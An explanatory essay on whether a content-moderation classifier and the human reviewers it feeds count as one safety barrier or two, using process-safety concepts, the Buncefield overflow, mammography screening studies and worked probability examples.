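# Human Review Behind Machine Learning Classifiers: One Safety Barrier or Two?

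## How items reach a human reviewer, and what counts as a barrier

Content moderation means finding and acting on posts, messages, images or accounts that are illegal or break a service's rules. Large services do much of it with machine learning classifiers, which score how likely an item is to be harmful or break a rule, and they employ people to review some of the items the classifiers select. AI developers use a similar arrangement for chatbot conversations. Because reviewers mostly see what a classifier selects for them, the classifier and the reviewers may not count as two safeguards, although operators often describe them that way. When a harmful item gets through, working out what failed depends partly on whether there were two safeguards in the first place.

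### From score to queue

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, describes a typical sequence in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which it wrote after two years of discussions with six service providers. A user posts something. Software compares it with databases of known banned material and blocks any match. Anything that doesn't match goes live, usually within seconds, and at about the same time a classifier checks it for violations that aren't in the databases.

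At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the classifier only predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. Separate enforcement software then determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to reviewers (Meta, *How enforcement technology works*, 2022).

What happens next depends on thresholds, the scores above which an operator flags an item or acts on it. A flag is the classifier's signal that an item needs action or review. With hypothetical cut-offs on a scale from 0 to 1, an operator might remove everything above 0.95, send everything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a person, and leave the rest alone. TikTok's *Content moderation* describes the same three outcomes. A video with no detected violation becomes available, a potential violation goes to the safety teams, and the system removes a video automatically when its confidence is high.

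How much falls into each band varies widely with the kind of harm. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), published under the EU's Digital Services Act, lists 23.8 million removals of non-advertising content in the EU in the first half of 2025. Automation, which includes database matching and limits on posting speed as well as classifiers, accounted for 19.3 million of them (81%). Nearly half of all removals were of spam, and 99% of those were automated, but the automated share was only 15% for bullying and harassment and 11% for violence and incitement.

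Items that need a human decision wait in a review queue, which is often ordered by priority rather than by arrival. Meta ranks items by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. The machine's estimate therefore affects both whether a person sees an item and how soon. While an item waits, it may stay up, perhaps with reduced visibility.

The details differ for chatbots, where there is often no post to take down. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run during a conversation. They can trigger extra instructions that steer the model's reply and, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. OpenAI's automated tools typically warn the user or block the response, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. People review flagged conversations or accounts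 afterwards. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, may bring in staff when automated review does not reach its confidence thresholds, according to its *Abuse monitoring*.

### Other routes to a reviewer

Ofcom found that services commonly show moderators only content that a classifier has identified or a user has reported. Only a few services have people check everything before publication.

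A user report can put an item in front of a person even if the classifier gave it a very low score, but not every report does. Where Meta's technology can analyse the reported content, Meta lets the technology determine, without a reviewer, whether to act. Meta manually reviews all formal notices of illegal content under the Digital Services Act, except duplicates, to which it applies the earlier decision. Facebook users filed about 654,000 such notices in the first half of 2025, and roughly one in five led to a removal or restriction. The median time to a first action was 9.2 hours.

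User reports account for a small share of enforcement. For most types of violation, Meta finds over 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. That percentage covers only content Meta acted on, so it doesn't measure how much harmful material both the software and users missed.

Someone whose post Meta removed can appeal, which may restore a harmless post but cannot find a harmful one that everybody overlooked. Someone who reported a post that Meta left up can also appeal, and this does catch items that got through. Meta counted 1.94 million appeals of this second kind about ordinary Facebook content in the same half-year, and 190,000 removals followed. Anthropic publishes figures for appeals by users who contest a ban. From January to June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000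 bans. Users in the EU can also take a complaint to an independent dispute-settlement body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one that hears complaints about content a platform removed and about potentially violating content it left up.

Reviewers also receive random samples. Meta audits samples of decisions by both its algorithms and its reviewers. Before it launches a new classifier, it runs the software in a mode that only logs what it would have done, and people check the log. It also uses labelled samples to estimate prevalence, the share of harmful items among those a person or system examines. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says AI tools will help with that measurement in future reports. This sampling measures error and would stop a particular harmful item only by chance.

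Outside referrals make up the remainder. EU authorities sent Meta 1,965 orders to act against illegal Facebook content in the first half of 2025. Trusted flaggers, organisations with official status whose notices get priority, filed a few hundred notices. AI developers also search for cases themselves. Anthropic's threat intelligence team compares the company's data with outside reporting and watches hacker forums, partly to find patterns that the company's detection systems might miss.

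### What the reviewer sees and may do

The fullest recent account from an AI developer is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). When OpenAI's automated systems flag a ChatGPT account or conversation, trained staff with limited access to user information assess the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. A reviewer can dismiss the case or lower its priority, escalate it for closer review, or find a violation, which may lead to a ban that extends to the user's other accounts. A small subset of cases goes on to an investigation that uses structured risk criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it judges that a threat to others is imminent and credible. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance.

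It is unclear how many flagged conversations a person opens. According to the April statement, trained personnel assess an account or conversation whenever the systems flag it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated a week later, says only that its team "may review" flagged content. An investigator would need to know which of these applied on the day of an incident.

Meta's reviewers each get a queue of posts to judge one at a time, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Sometimes the post alone is enough, as with a nude image. Bullying is harder to judge because it depends on how the people know each other. Meta sends possible cases to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise. Reviewers may get extra context, such as the different uses of a slur, and they can escalate to specialists. Meta also gives some reviewers a tool that highlights slurs and the names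 of dangerous organisations.

According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, reviewers mark which policy a post broke, and those labels become training data for the classifiers. Reviewers' decisions therefore affect which posts the software later selects for them to see. The link is more direct at Microsoft, which asks its reviewers to confirm or correct the machine's classification, so they apparently start from its answer.

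### Barriers, demands and errors

Process safety, the engineering discipline that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, has a developed vocabulary for counting safeguards. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018) sets out a standard version. The book is a joint work by Britain's Energy Institute and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS).

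A barrier is a measure that can, on its own, stop a threat from causing a harmful event or limit the consequences. It may have several parts, such as the sensor, controller and valve in a shut-off system. CCPS requires every barrier to be effective, independent and auditable, and an active barrier must also detect, decide and act. Engineers call a barrier an "independent protection layer" when they credit it with its own risk reduction because it has these properties. A measure that only helps keep a barrier from deteriorating, such as a maintenance schedule, is a degradation control and may not meet all of these requirements.

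A bow-tie diagram shows threats on the left, with lines running through prevention barriers to a central knot, the "top event", which is the moment control is lost. From the knot, lines run through mitigation barriers to the consequences on the right. For a video platform, the threat might be a user uploading footage of an attack, and the top event might be the footage reaching other users. A check before publication would then be a prevention barrier, while a check on a video already published would be a mitigation barrier, because it can only limit how many people watch.

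Two barriers are independent when the failure of one neither causes the failure of the other nor makes it more likely. Dependence is the degree to which it does make it more likely. CCPS puts the same idea in terms of causes: no significant common mode of failure should exist that would degrade both barriers at once. In symbols, for barriers A and B that both face the same threat,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

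Independence is what allows an analyst to replace the last term with the plain failure rate of B.

A demand is an occasion when a barrier needs to work. A sprinkler faces no demand in a building that never catches fire, and a reviewer faces none from an item they are never shown. Failure rates are normally measured per demand, so a reviewer who catches nine in ten of the harmful items they are shown may still catch far fewer than nine in ten of the harmful items on the service.

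A miss is a harmful item that a classifier or reviewer lets through. A false alarm is a harmless item that one of them flags or acts on as harmful. Ofcom and most engineers call these false negatives and false positives. Lowering a given classifier's threshold generally reduces misses and adds false alarms.

Operators tend to hear more about false alarms than about misses, because people complain when their posts disappear. Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate", which is the share of automatic actions that it later reversed and so does not count misses. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025, while for ordinary Facebook content in EU languages it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta acknowledges that the rate is only a rough indicator, since not every reversal corrects a mistake and some mistakes are never reversed.

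### Why the count matters after an incident

Retrospective analysis is the study of a past incident to establish which barriers existed, which ones the incident tested and which failed. Investigators use the findings to decide what to repair, and risk analysts use them to revise their estimate of how often such incidents will happen.

Counting too many barriers makes the risk estimate too low. In layer of protection analysis, a common method in process safety, an analyst takes one accident scenario at a time and combines the frequency of the starting event with the failure probability of each protection layer. For example, a storage tank might have two overfill alarms, each of which fails on 1 demand in 10. If the alarms are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 100. But if both read from the same level gauge, and gauge faults cause nearly all the failures, the alarms fail together on close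 to 1 demand in 10. An analyst who credited two barriers would then understate the risk about tenfold.

Counting too many barriers can also mislead an investigation. Investigators who hear that two barriers failed may assume a coincidence that is unlikely to recur, and look for what each barrier did wrong. A moderation team may then question reviewers about an item they never saw, and pay for retraining when the fault lay in a threshold. Counting too few barriers can also do harm, because an operator who dismisses a working safeguard may well cut its budget.

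### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy. A service receives 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%. That rate is plausible, since Meta put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16% in late 2025, though Meta counts views rather than items.

The classifier flags 10,000 items, including 800 of the harmful ones. The service blocks nothing without human review, so people review all 10,000. This is more like how Meta handles threats than how it handles spam. Users don't report items, nobody samples the unflagged ones, and how long an item waits for review makes no difference.

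| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged and reviewed | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged, never reviewed | 200 | 989,800 | 990,000 |

Harmful items make up 8% of what the reviewers see, against 0.1% of what the service receives. The reviewers confirm 90% of the harmful items in front of them, which comes to 720, and the service stops those. They pass the other 80 as harmless. (How many of the 9,200 false alarms they wrongly uphold is a separate matter, and does not affect the count of harmful items.)

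Of the 280 harmful items that get through, reviewers see and misjudge 80, and no person sees the other 200.

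## The case for counting classifier and reviewer as one barrier

In the invented example, 280 of the 1,000 harmful items got through. The classifier failed to flag 200 of them, and reviewers passed the other 80 as harmless. An engineer who applied the usual rules of process safety would count all 280 as failures of one barrier made up of the classifier and the reviewers.

CCPS wrote its bow-tie guidance mainly for people who manage risks at industrial plants, so applying it to content moderation is an analogy, though CCPS says the ideas work outside process safety. It published the guidance as a "concept book", its name for a book on newer techniques that have not become standard practice or that the industry has not agreed on.

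### Detect, decide and act

An active barrier has to respond to events, whereas a passive one, such as a blast wall, works just by being there. The three elements of an active barrier are detecting, deciding and acting. In an automatic shut-off system, the sensor detects, the controller decides and the valve acts.

Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), members of the committee behind the book, summarized its rules in *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* while they were finishing it. They classify active barriers by whether people or technology perform each element. The moderation examples in this table are additions to their scheme.

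| Type | Detect | Decide | Act | Plant example | Moderation example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active hardware | Technology | Technology | Technology | Automatic shutdown system | Classifier removes a post without review |
| Active hardware and human | Technology | Person | Technology or person | Gas alarm, then a person's decision to evacuate | Classifier flags a post and a reviewer decides |
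| Active human | Person | Person | Person, using equipment | Operator finds and isolates a leak on a walk-round | Moderator checks every post before publication |

A classifier that only flags items supplies the first element, detection. If nobody opens the review queue, the flags stop nothing, so the classifier can't be an effective barrier on its own. Reviewers who see only flagged items can decide and act, but they can't detect an item that the classifier didn't flag. The classifier and reviewers therefore meet the definition only when combined, which makes them one barrier.

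A mitigation barrier, on the right-hand side of a bow tie, passes the test more easily because it only has to reduce the harm significantly. If software automatically limits the spread of a flagged post while it waits for review, the classifier and that software might together qualify as a mitigation barrier without a reviewer. But the review would depend on the same flag, so it would not be independent of that barrier.

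Manton and colleagues group equipment and tasks in this way partly to avoid overstating the number of barriers in a diagram. They expect a line on a bow tie to have between two and five barriers. In their experience, longer lines often include several items that would fail together, which gives managers a false sense of security.

### Where a protection layer begins and ends

Layer of protection analysis similarly treats an alarm and the operator's response to it as parts of one independent protection layer (IPL). Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, recalls that when he began reading plants' hazard reports in 1978, a safeguard might be listed only as "PAHH-702", the tag for a very-high-pressure alarm. That entry covers detecting the pressure and sounding the alarm, but not the operator's response. Dowell would write instead that the operator responds to PAHH-702 by closing manual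 valve 703 in the feed line. The IPL then runs from the sensor, through the alarm and the operator, to the valve.

Dowell draws the boundary this widely for two reasons. First, he adds up the failure probabilities of all the elements, so leaving one out makes the layer look more reliable than it is. Second, people tend not to test or maintain the elements they leave out. For example, the valve may be chained open, or the operator who covers for holidays may never have practised the response. A platform that lists only "hate-speech classifier" among its safeguards runs a similar risk, because an auditor reading that entry has no reason to ask who reviews the flags at weekends.

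In one of Dowell's examples, a plant's operators are away at weekends, so the alarm for a nearly full tank sounds in the boiler house, which always has staff. The boiler operator radios the tank's operator or an emergency team, and whoever responds closes the valves. Dowell treats the alarm hardware, the boiler operator, the radio, the responder and the valves as a single candidate layer, and includes the failure probability of each.

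OpenAI's practice of passing some cases from a first reviewer to investigators, and occasionally to the police, is similar. An extra stage may well improve decisions, but if an operator acts only when every stage agrees, each added stage is another chance to wrongly clear a harmful item. Suppose a second reviewer checked the 720 items confirmed in the running example and upheld 95% of them. The service would then stop 684 items and miss 316, up from 280.

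*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) states that no single failure may disable two protection layers, and that a layer includes its entire sub-system. Reviewers who depend on flags fail this test because one low score prevents both the flag and the review.

### The Buncefield overflow

The best-known accident of this kind happened at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. On the evening of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 began to fill with petrol from a pipeline. A gauge displayed the tank's level on a screen in the control room. The same gauge drove three alarms, set at successively higher levels, and the supervisors relied on these alarms to control the filling.

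Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency investigated together as the Competent Authority, the regulator for major accident hazards. Their report, *Buncefield* (2011), describes how the gauge stuck at 03:05. The level on the screen stopped rising while the tank went on filling, so the reading never got high enough to trigger any of the three alarms. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. It exploded shortly after 06:00. Nobody died, but more than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

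Counting each alarm as a barrier would have given three, plus the supervisors, but all of them depended on one gauge. A platform has much the same problem if it sets several thresholds on one classifier's score, perhaps one to limit a post's spread, one to queue it for review and one to remove it. A wrong score can affect all of them.

The supervisors at Buncefield had slightly more to go on than a reviewer usually has. The frozen reading was available on screen, although the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four. Later versions of the gauging software could also sound an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. A reviewer who never receives an item has no such sign of a problem, so in this respect the case for a single barrier is stronger in moderation than at Buncefield.

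The tank also had a separate high-level switch, set above the three alarms, that did not use the gauge's reading. It was meant to close the valves on the incoming pipelines automatically and sound its own alarm, so it could have stopped the overflow even if every supervisor had missed the problem. A second barrier needs to add this kind of independent protection. In moderation, the nearest equivalent would be a route to removal that doesn't start from the classifier's score, such as a user report that goes straight to a person.

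The switch also failed, for a different mechanical reason. After testing, a padlock had to hold the switch's test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and installed the switch without it.

These two faults had some shared background. The same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, but staff did not record this in the defect log. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. The Competent Authority found that managers had never examined how unreliable the two systems were together. Separate equipment therefore made a second barrier possible at Buncefield but did not make it fully independent. Some analysts would rather measure that kind of dependence than decide whether to count one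 barrier or two.

### Why the answer is 280 and not 20

The classifier in the running example misses 200 of 1,000 harmful items, a miss rate of 0.2. The reviewers miss 80 of the 800 harmful items they see, a miss rate of 0.1. An analyst who took these for two independent barriers would multiply the rates:

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 20 harmful items getting through.

But the service stops an item only if the classifier flags it and a reviewer then confirms it. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Everything else gets through:

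1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28, or 280 harmful items.

The classifier and reviewer form what engineers call a series arrangement, in which the whole system fails if either part fails. Multiplying their failure rates is right for a parallel arrangement, in which an item gets through only if both barriers fail.

The gap of 260 items comes from two mistakes. Reviewers never see the 200 items the classifier missed, but multiplying counts 90% of them, or 180 items, as caught in review. It also treats all 800 flagged items as stopped, although reviewers release 80 of them. Correcting both mistakes raises the original estimate of 20 to 20 + 180 + 80 = 280.

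Dowell's method of adding the failure probabilities gives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, or 300 items. This is slightly too high because it applies the reviewers' failure probability to all 1,000 harmful items, when they saw only 800. The difference hardly matters for the much smaller probabilities that engineers usually work with.

The choice of formula also affects where an operator should spend money. Suppose that it can afford to halve one of the two miss rates. If the barriers were independent, either change would cut the number of items getting through from 20 to 10, and the operator could pick the cheaper one. In the series arrangement, halving the reviewers' miss rate leaves 240 items getting through, and halving the classifier's leaves 190. (This ignores the extra harmless items that reviewers would have to read if the operator improved the classifier's miss rate by lowering its threshold.)

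Even perfect reviewers would leave 200. Plant alarms have the same kind of limit. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013), a conference paper on how much risk reduction to credit to an alarm, includes example calculations in which the hardware alone fails on 4.5% of demands, or 2.4% if it has a safety rating. Even with a perfect operator, an alarm with that hardware could not get its failure rate down to 1%.

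### When the classifier also blocks items itself

When software removes the highest-scoring items by itself, it detects, decides and acts, so it is a complete barrier of the active-hardware type. Items with middling scores go to a barrier made up of software and people. On a diagram, these could easily look like two barriers in a row.

However, an item meets only one of them. Depending on its score, it may go to the blocking route or the review route, but if the classifier wrongly gives it a very low score, neither route will stop it. Bridges and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement at plants, where a control system keeps a process stable and also displays alarms to an operator. They say that if an analyst has already counted the control system as a protection layer, its alarms cannot count as another, with an exception for some shared control-system hardware.

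Suppose the classifier in the running example blocks 500 of the 800 harmful items that score above the lower threshold and queues the other 300 for review. Reviewers confirm 270 of those (90%) and release 30. Together with the 200 that the classifier never flagged, 230 harmful items get through. An analyst who counted two independent barriers would multiply the blocking route's miss rate of 0.5 by the reviewers' miss rate of 0.1 and predict only 50.

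Automatic blocking helps here because reviewers can no longer release any of the 500 high-scoring items. The number of harmful items that get through is 230, down from 280 when people reviewed everything. But nobody checks the harmless items that the classifier blocks by mistake, and stopping those mistakes is one reason to treat human review as a barrier against a separate threat.

Database matching is different because the matching software detects problems in its own way and can block a post by itself. It may therefore count as a separate barrier against copies of known material, provided that nothing else causes both systems to fail. It offers no protection against new material.

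### How much credit to give an alarm

Safety engineers broadly agree that an alarm and the response to it belong together, but they disagree about how much protection the pair provides. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), which reported a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners worldwide, found that some companies gave alarms no credit, while others assumed that an alarm reduced risk by a factor of up to 100.

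Part of the disagreement is about how reliably operators respond to alarms. An operator flooded with alarms, many of them trivial, is less likely to respond correctly to an important one, so *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* recommends assuming a failure probability of at least 0.5 unless the plant has reviewed its alarms and shown that the system performs acceptably. Bridges and colleagues allow a probability no lower than 0.1 and require the plant to validate that figure.

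Here is what these assumptions would mean for 1,000 harmful items, if analysts treated flags and human review as they treat alarms.

| Assumption about the whole layer | Failure probability | Harmful items getting through |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 1 | 1,000 |
| Alarm system unproven | At least 0.5 | At least 500 |
| Best case for Bridges and colleagues | 0.1 | 100 |
| Most generous practice in the 2013 survey | 0.01 | 10 |

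The figure in the running example, 280, falls between the second and third rows. Bridges and colleagues give no credit to a human response that fails more than one time in ten, so a layer with a failure probability of 0.28 would probably get none. That seems too strict for moderation, where stopping 720 of 1,000 harmful posts is clearly better than stopping none, though the cut-off may suit a plant where a single failure can cause an explosion.

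The evidence for the 0.1 figure is also narrower than it looks. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies in which a supervisor or engineer typically handed an operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. The operators passed all 98 tests, which covered 12 tasks. Some tasks had only five tests, and an operator who fails one time in ten would pass five in a row about 59% of the time. The combined result is much stronger evidence if the tasks are similar enough to pool.

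However, the drills measured success only once the operator had the card. They didn't test whether the alarm would sound or whether operators would notice it. The reviewers' 90% in the running example has the same limitation, since it covers only items the classifier had flagged.

### Finding the part that failed

A sensible objection to counting the classifier and reviewer as one barrier is that it hides what went wrong. If an incident is reported only as a "moderation" failure, the operator doesn't know whether to change the classifier's threshold or retrain its reviewers.

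The committee behind the bow-tie book ran into this problem in a companion paper, *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book* (2017). Manton, Johnson and colleagues redraw a poor diagram of a tank overflow so that "alarm and operator response" becomes one barrier, and they acknowledge that the new diagram no longer shows the human factors, good or bad.

Their solution is to record how each barrier can fail. They call a condition that stops a barrier from working a degradation factor, and they want it described specifically, because "the barrier fails" is too vague to be useful. Their two examples for the tank alarm are that it has broken without anybody noticing and that the operators don't respond properly. Maintenance and testing guard against the first. To guard against the second, the plant needs to make sure that operators can see the alarm, know what to do,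 and are physically and mentally fit to do it.

A second, more detailed diagram can then show the causes of one of these factors. For instance, operators may know the correct response but miss the alarm because too many others are sounding. This lets investigators record the detail while keeping the main diagram simple.

The same approach works for the 280 items in the running example. An investigator would record 200 failures to detect, where the classifier's score was below the threshold, and 80 failures to decide, where a reviewer saw the item and passed it. The example has no failures to act, which would occur if a reviewer confirmed a violation but the removal tool didn't work. All 280 count against one barrier, and the operator can still see that most were failures to detect. To separate the 200 from the 80, the operator needs records of which items its reviewers opened.

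In this scheme, reviewer training, written policies and checks on the classifier's accuracy would be degradation controls. So would a team that audits a sample of reviewers' decisions to find out who needs more training. These controls may improve the barrier a good deal, but they don't count as extra barriers, and Manton and colleagues describe drawing them that way as a frequent error.

The committee also recommends giving each barrier a single owner, responsible for making sure all of it works. On a chemical site, the unit's operations manager might own both an alarm and the response to it. Moderation could benefit from the same arrangement. Without it, the engineers can report a miss rate of 20% and the head of review can report 10%, both correctly, while nobody is responsible for reporting the combined miss rate of 28%.

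## The case for two barriers with measured dependence

Counting the classifier and the reviewers as one barrier assumes that review always fails when the classifier does, while counting them as two independent barriers assumes that the classifier's failure doesn't affect the reviewers' chance of missing a harmful item. Both assumptions are guesses at the chance that a reviewer misses a harmful item the classifier has missed. Some analysts would rather estimate that chance than argue about whether to count one barrier or two.

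Their methods come from research on duplicated software and from safety studies of nuclear plants. The application closest to content moderation is breast cancer screening, where a person and a program also search many harmless cases for a few serious ones.

### A reader and a program examining the same X-rays

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled a computer aid for breast screening. A specialist, called a reader, examines a patient's X-ray films and decides whether to recall her for more tests. The program marks features for the reader to examine but doesn't recommend a decision, and readers get emphatic instructions not to ignore unmarked areas. The models cover only patients who have cancer, so every failure is a miss.

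In the first model, "parallel detection", the reader studies the films alone, then looks at the program's marks and reconsiders. The reader or the program has to notice the suspicious feature, and the reader then has to judge it correctly. If all the possible failures are independent,

P(cancer missed) = MH + (1 − MH) × C,

where M is the chance that the program overlooks the feature, H is the chance that the reader overlooks it, and C is the chance that the reader misjudges a feature after one of them has noticed it. With invented values of M = 0.1, H = 0.2 and C = 0.05, the reader and program together miss 6.9% of cancers. The reader alone would miss 24%.

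Strigini and colleagues doubt that this model fits real practice. The same films may be hard for both the program and the reader, in which case M and H can't simply be multiplied. Readers may not notice and judge features in separate steps, which would make H and C difficult to measure. They may also judge a feature differently when the program has marked it, and they can look at the marks before they study the films.

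In the second model, "sequential operation", the reader sees the films and the marks together:

P(reader misses) = P(program succeeds) × P(reader misses, given success) + P(program fails) × P(reader misses, given failure).

This is true however the marks affect the reader, because it is a rule of probability. But using it requires measuring both of the reader's miss rates separately for different kinds of case. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical figures that they consider realistic in size.

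| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in a trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in ordinary screening | 90% | 10% |
| Program misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the program succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the program fails | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

Readers miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial but 18.9% in ordinary screening, only because the mix of cases differs. Suppose the program's designers can cut its miss rate tenfold for either the easy cancers or the difficult ones. Improving the program on difficult cancers lowers the readers' miss rate in ordinary screening from 18.9% to 17.1%. Improving it on easy cancers lowers the readers' miss rate only to 18.7%, even though easy cancers are nine times as common there.

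A program failure raises the reader's miss rate by only 4 percentage points on an easy cancer, but by 50 points on a difficult one. Even with a perfect program, readers would miss 16.6% of cancers in ordinary screening unless their own performance improved.

### Why difficult cases make failures coincide

Engineers sometimes have separate teams write two programs for the same job, hoping the programs will fail on different inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review the research on this practice in *Modeling software design diversity*. They conclude that it improves reliability, that researchers disagree about how much, and that engineers cannot justifiably assume the programs fail independently.

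In the 1980s, the software reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee explained why independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs: some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Miller later extended their result. The same argument applies to a classifier and a reviewer.

Take one kind of harmful item. Let c be the chance that the classifier misses an item of that kind, and r the chance that a reviewer does. Suppose that, once the kind of item is known, a miss by the classifier tells an analyst nothing more about whether the reviewer will miss it. Then both miss it with probability c × r. The overall chance that both miss is the average of c × r across all kinds, weighted by how common each kind is. Writing E for that average,

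P(both miss) = E[c × r].

The covariance of c and r, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is by definition E[c × r] − E[c] × E[r]. Substituting gives

P(both miss) = E[c] × E[r] + cov(c, r).

The first term is the product of the average miss rates. The covariance corrects that product, and it is positive when the kinds of item that are difficult for the classifier also tend to be difficult for people.

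Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that come from the same development process, so the same inputs are difficult for all of them. Then c and r are equal and the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative, so on average such programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would. Littlewood and Miller allowed for different development processes. The covariance can then be small or even negative. If it is negative, the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Even if the covariance is positive, Eckhardt and Lee's result remains the worst case, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*.

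A classifier and a person are very different detectors, so Littlewood and Miller's version seems right for moderation. But Meta trains its classifiers partly on reviewers' decisions. If reviewers consistently pass some kind of harmful post, the classifier may learn to pass it too, and each round of retraining could change the covariance.

There is some direct evidence that people and programs find the same cases difficult. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) analysed a trial in which 50 readers judged 60 cancers mixed in with normal cases. Without the program's marks, the readers got 741 of their 2,994 decisions about the cancers wrong (24.7%). The program had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those 741 decisions. In the other 427, or 14.3% of all decisions about the cancers, the reader and the program both failed.

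Readers were significantly more likely to miss the cancers that the program missed. They hadn't seen its marks, so the overlap must have come from the films. This doesn't show whether marks also change readers' judgement. Alberdi and colleagues suggest tuning such a program for the cases that readers tend to get wrong. This might help more than raising its average score, but they did not test the idea.

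### An example in which reviewers see everything

Suppose a small service's classifier removes every item it flags, and people check every item the service receives without knowing what the classifier did. A harmful item then gets through only if both miss it. The miss rates below are invented.

| Kind of harmful item | Share | Classifier misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
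| Ordinary | 90% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Difficult | 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Weighted average | | 0.18 | 0.095 | 0.0495 |

Multiplying the average miss rates gives 0.18 × 0.095 = 0.0171, so an analyst who had only those averages would expect about 17 of every 1,000 harmful items to get through. The true rate is 0.0495, or about 50 of every 1,000. The difference, 0.0324, is the covariance. Difficult items make up a tenth of the harmful items but 91% of those that both the classifier and the reviewer miss.

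Reviewers miss 27.5% of the items that the classifier missed (0.0495 ÷ 0.18), nearly three times their average rate, but they still catch the other 72.5%. Treating the two safeguards as a single barrier would leave out these catches, about 130 in every 1,000 harmful items. Assuming independence would overstate them by about 32.

In this example, reviewers miss 27.5% of the items the classifier missed but only 5.5% of the items it caught, even though they never knew what the classifier had done. An investigator could wrongly conclude from these rates that the classifier's failure to flag items had misled the reviewers. Strigini and colleagues warn that a gap like this may show only that the data mix easier cases with harder ones. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator has to compare items of similar difficulty.

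The figure of 0.0495 has the same problem. If some difficult items are much harder than others for both the classifier and the reviewers, sorting items into just two kinds still underestimates how often both miss.

### Five levels of dependence

Nuclear plant analysts often have to estimate how two failures are related without data. Many use a scale from a handbook that Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, completed in 1983. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the approach in a draft, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

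One of their examples has an operator who must reopen two valves after maintenance, where either valve is enough for the system to work. The chance of forgetting any given valve is 1 in 100. If the two lapses were independent, the operator would forget both 1 time in 10,000. But the valves are side by side, and an operator who forgets one is certain to forget the other, so the chance of forgetting both is 1 in 100.

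Most pairs of tasks fall between this extreme and complete independence. Swain and Guttmann describe dependence as a continuum and pick five points on it. They call the second task N, and the formulas below also use N for the chance of failing at that task without dependence. Each formula gives the chance of failing at the second task after the first has failed. The last two columns apply the scale to moderation, with N = 0.1 for the reviewer and a miss rate of 0.2 for the classifier, as in the running example.

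| Level | Formula | Reviewer's miss rate after a classifier miss | Both miss, per 1,000 harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 20 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.145 | 29 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.229 | 46 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 110 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 200 |

In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) rewrite all five formulas as a + (1 − a) × N, where a is the degree of dependence. (THERP is the handbook's method.) The five levels set a at 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100%. The reviewers in the previous example, whose miss rate rose from 9.5% on average to 27.5% after a classifier miss, would have a degree of dependence of about 20%, between moderate and high.

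To choose a level of dependence, an analyst considers how close the two tasks are in time and space and how closely their functions are related. Swain and Guttmann advise an analyst who is unsure between two levels to choose the higher, which gives the more cautious estimate of failure. By these criteria, the analyst should assign a higher level to a reviewer who sees the classifier's score beside a post than to one who receives the post days later from a user report, without the score.

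The draft also covers the case where a colleague checks a person's work. Under complete dependence, the checker would never catch an error, so the pair would fail as often as the first person alone. Swain and Guttmann think complete dependence is unlikely for a checker, but they also call complete independence "most unusual".

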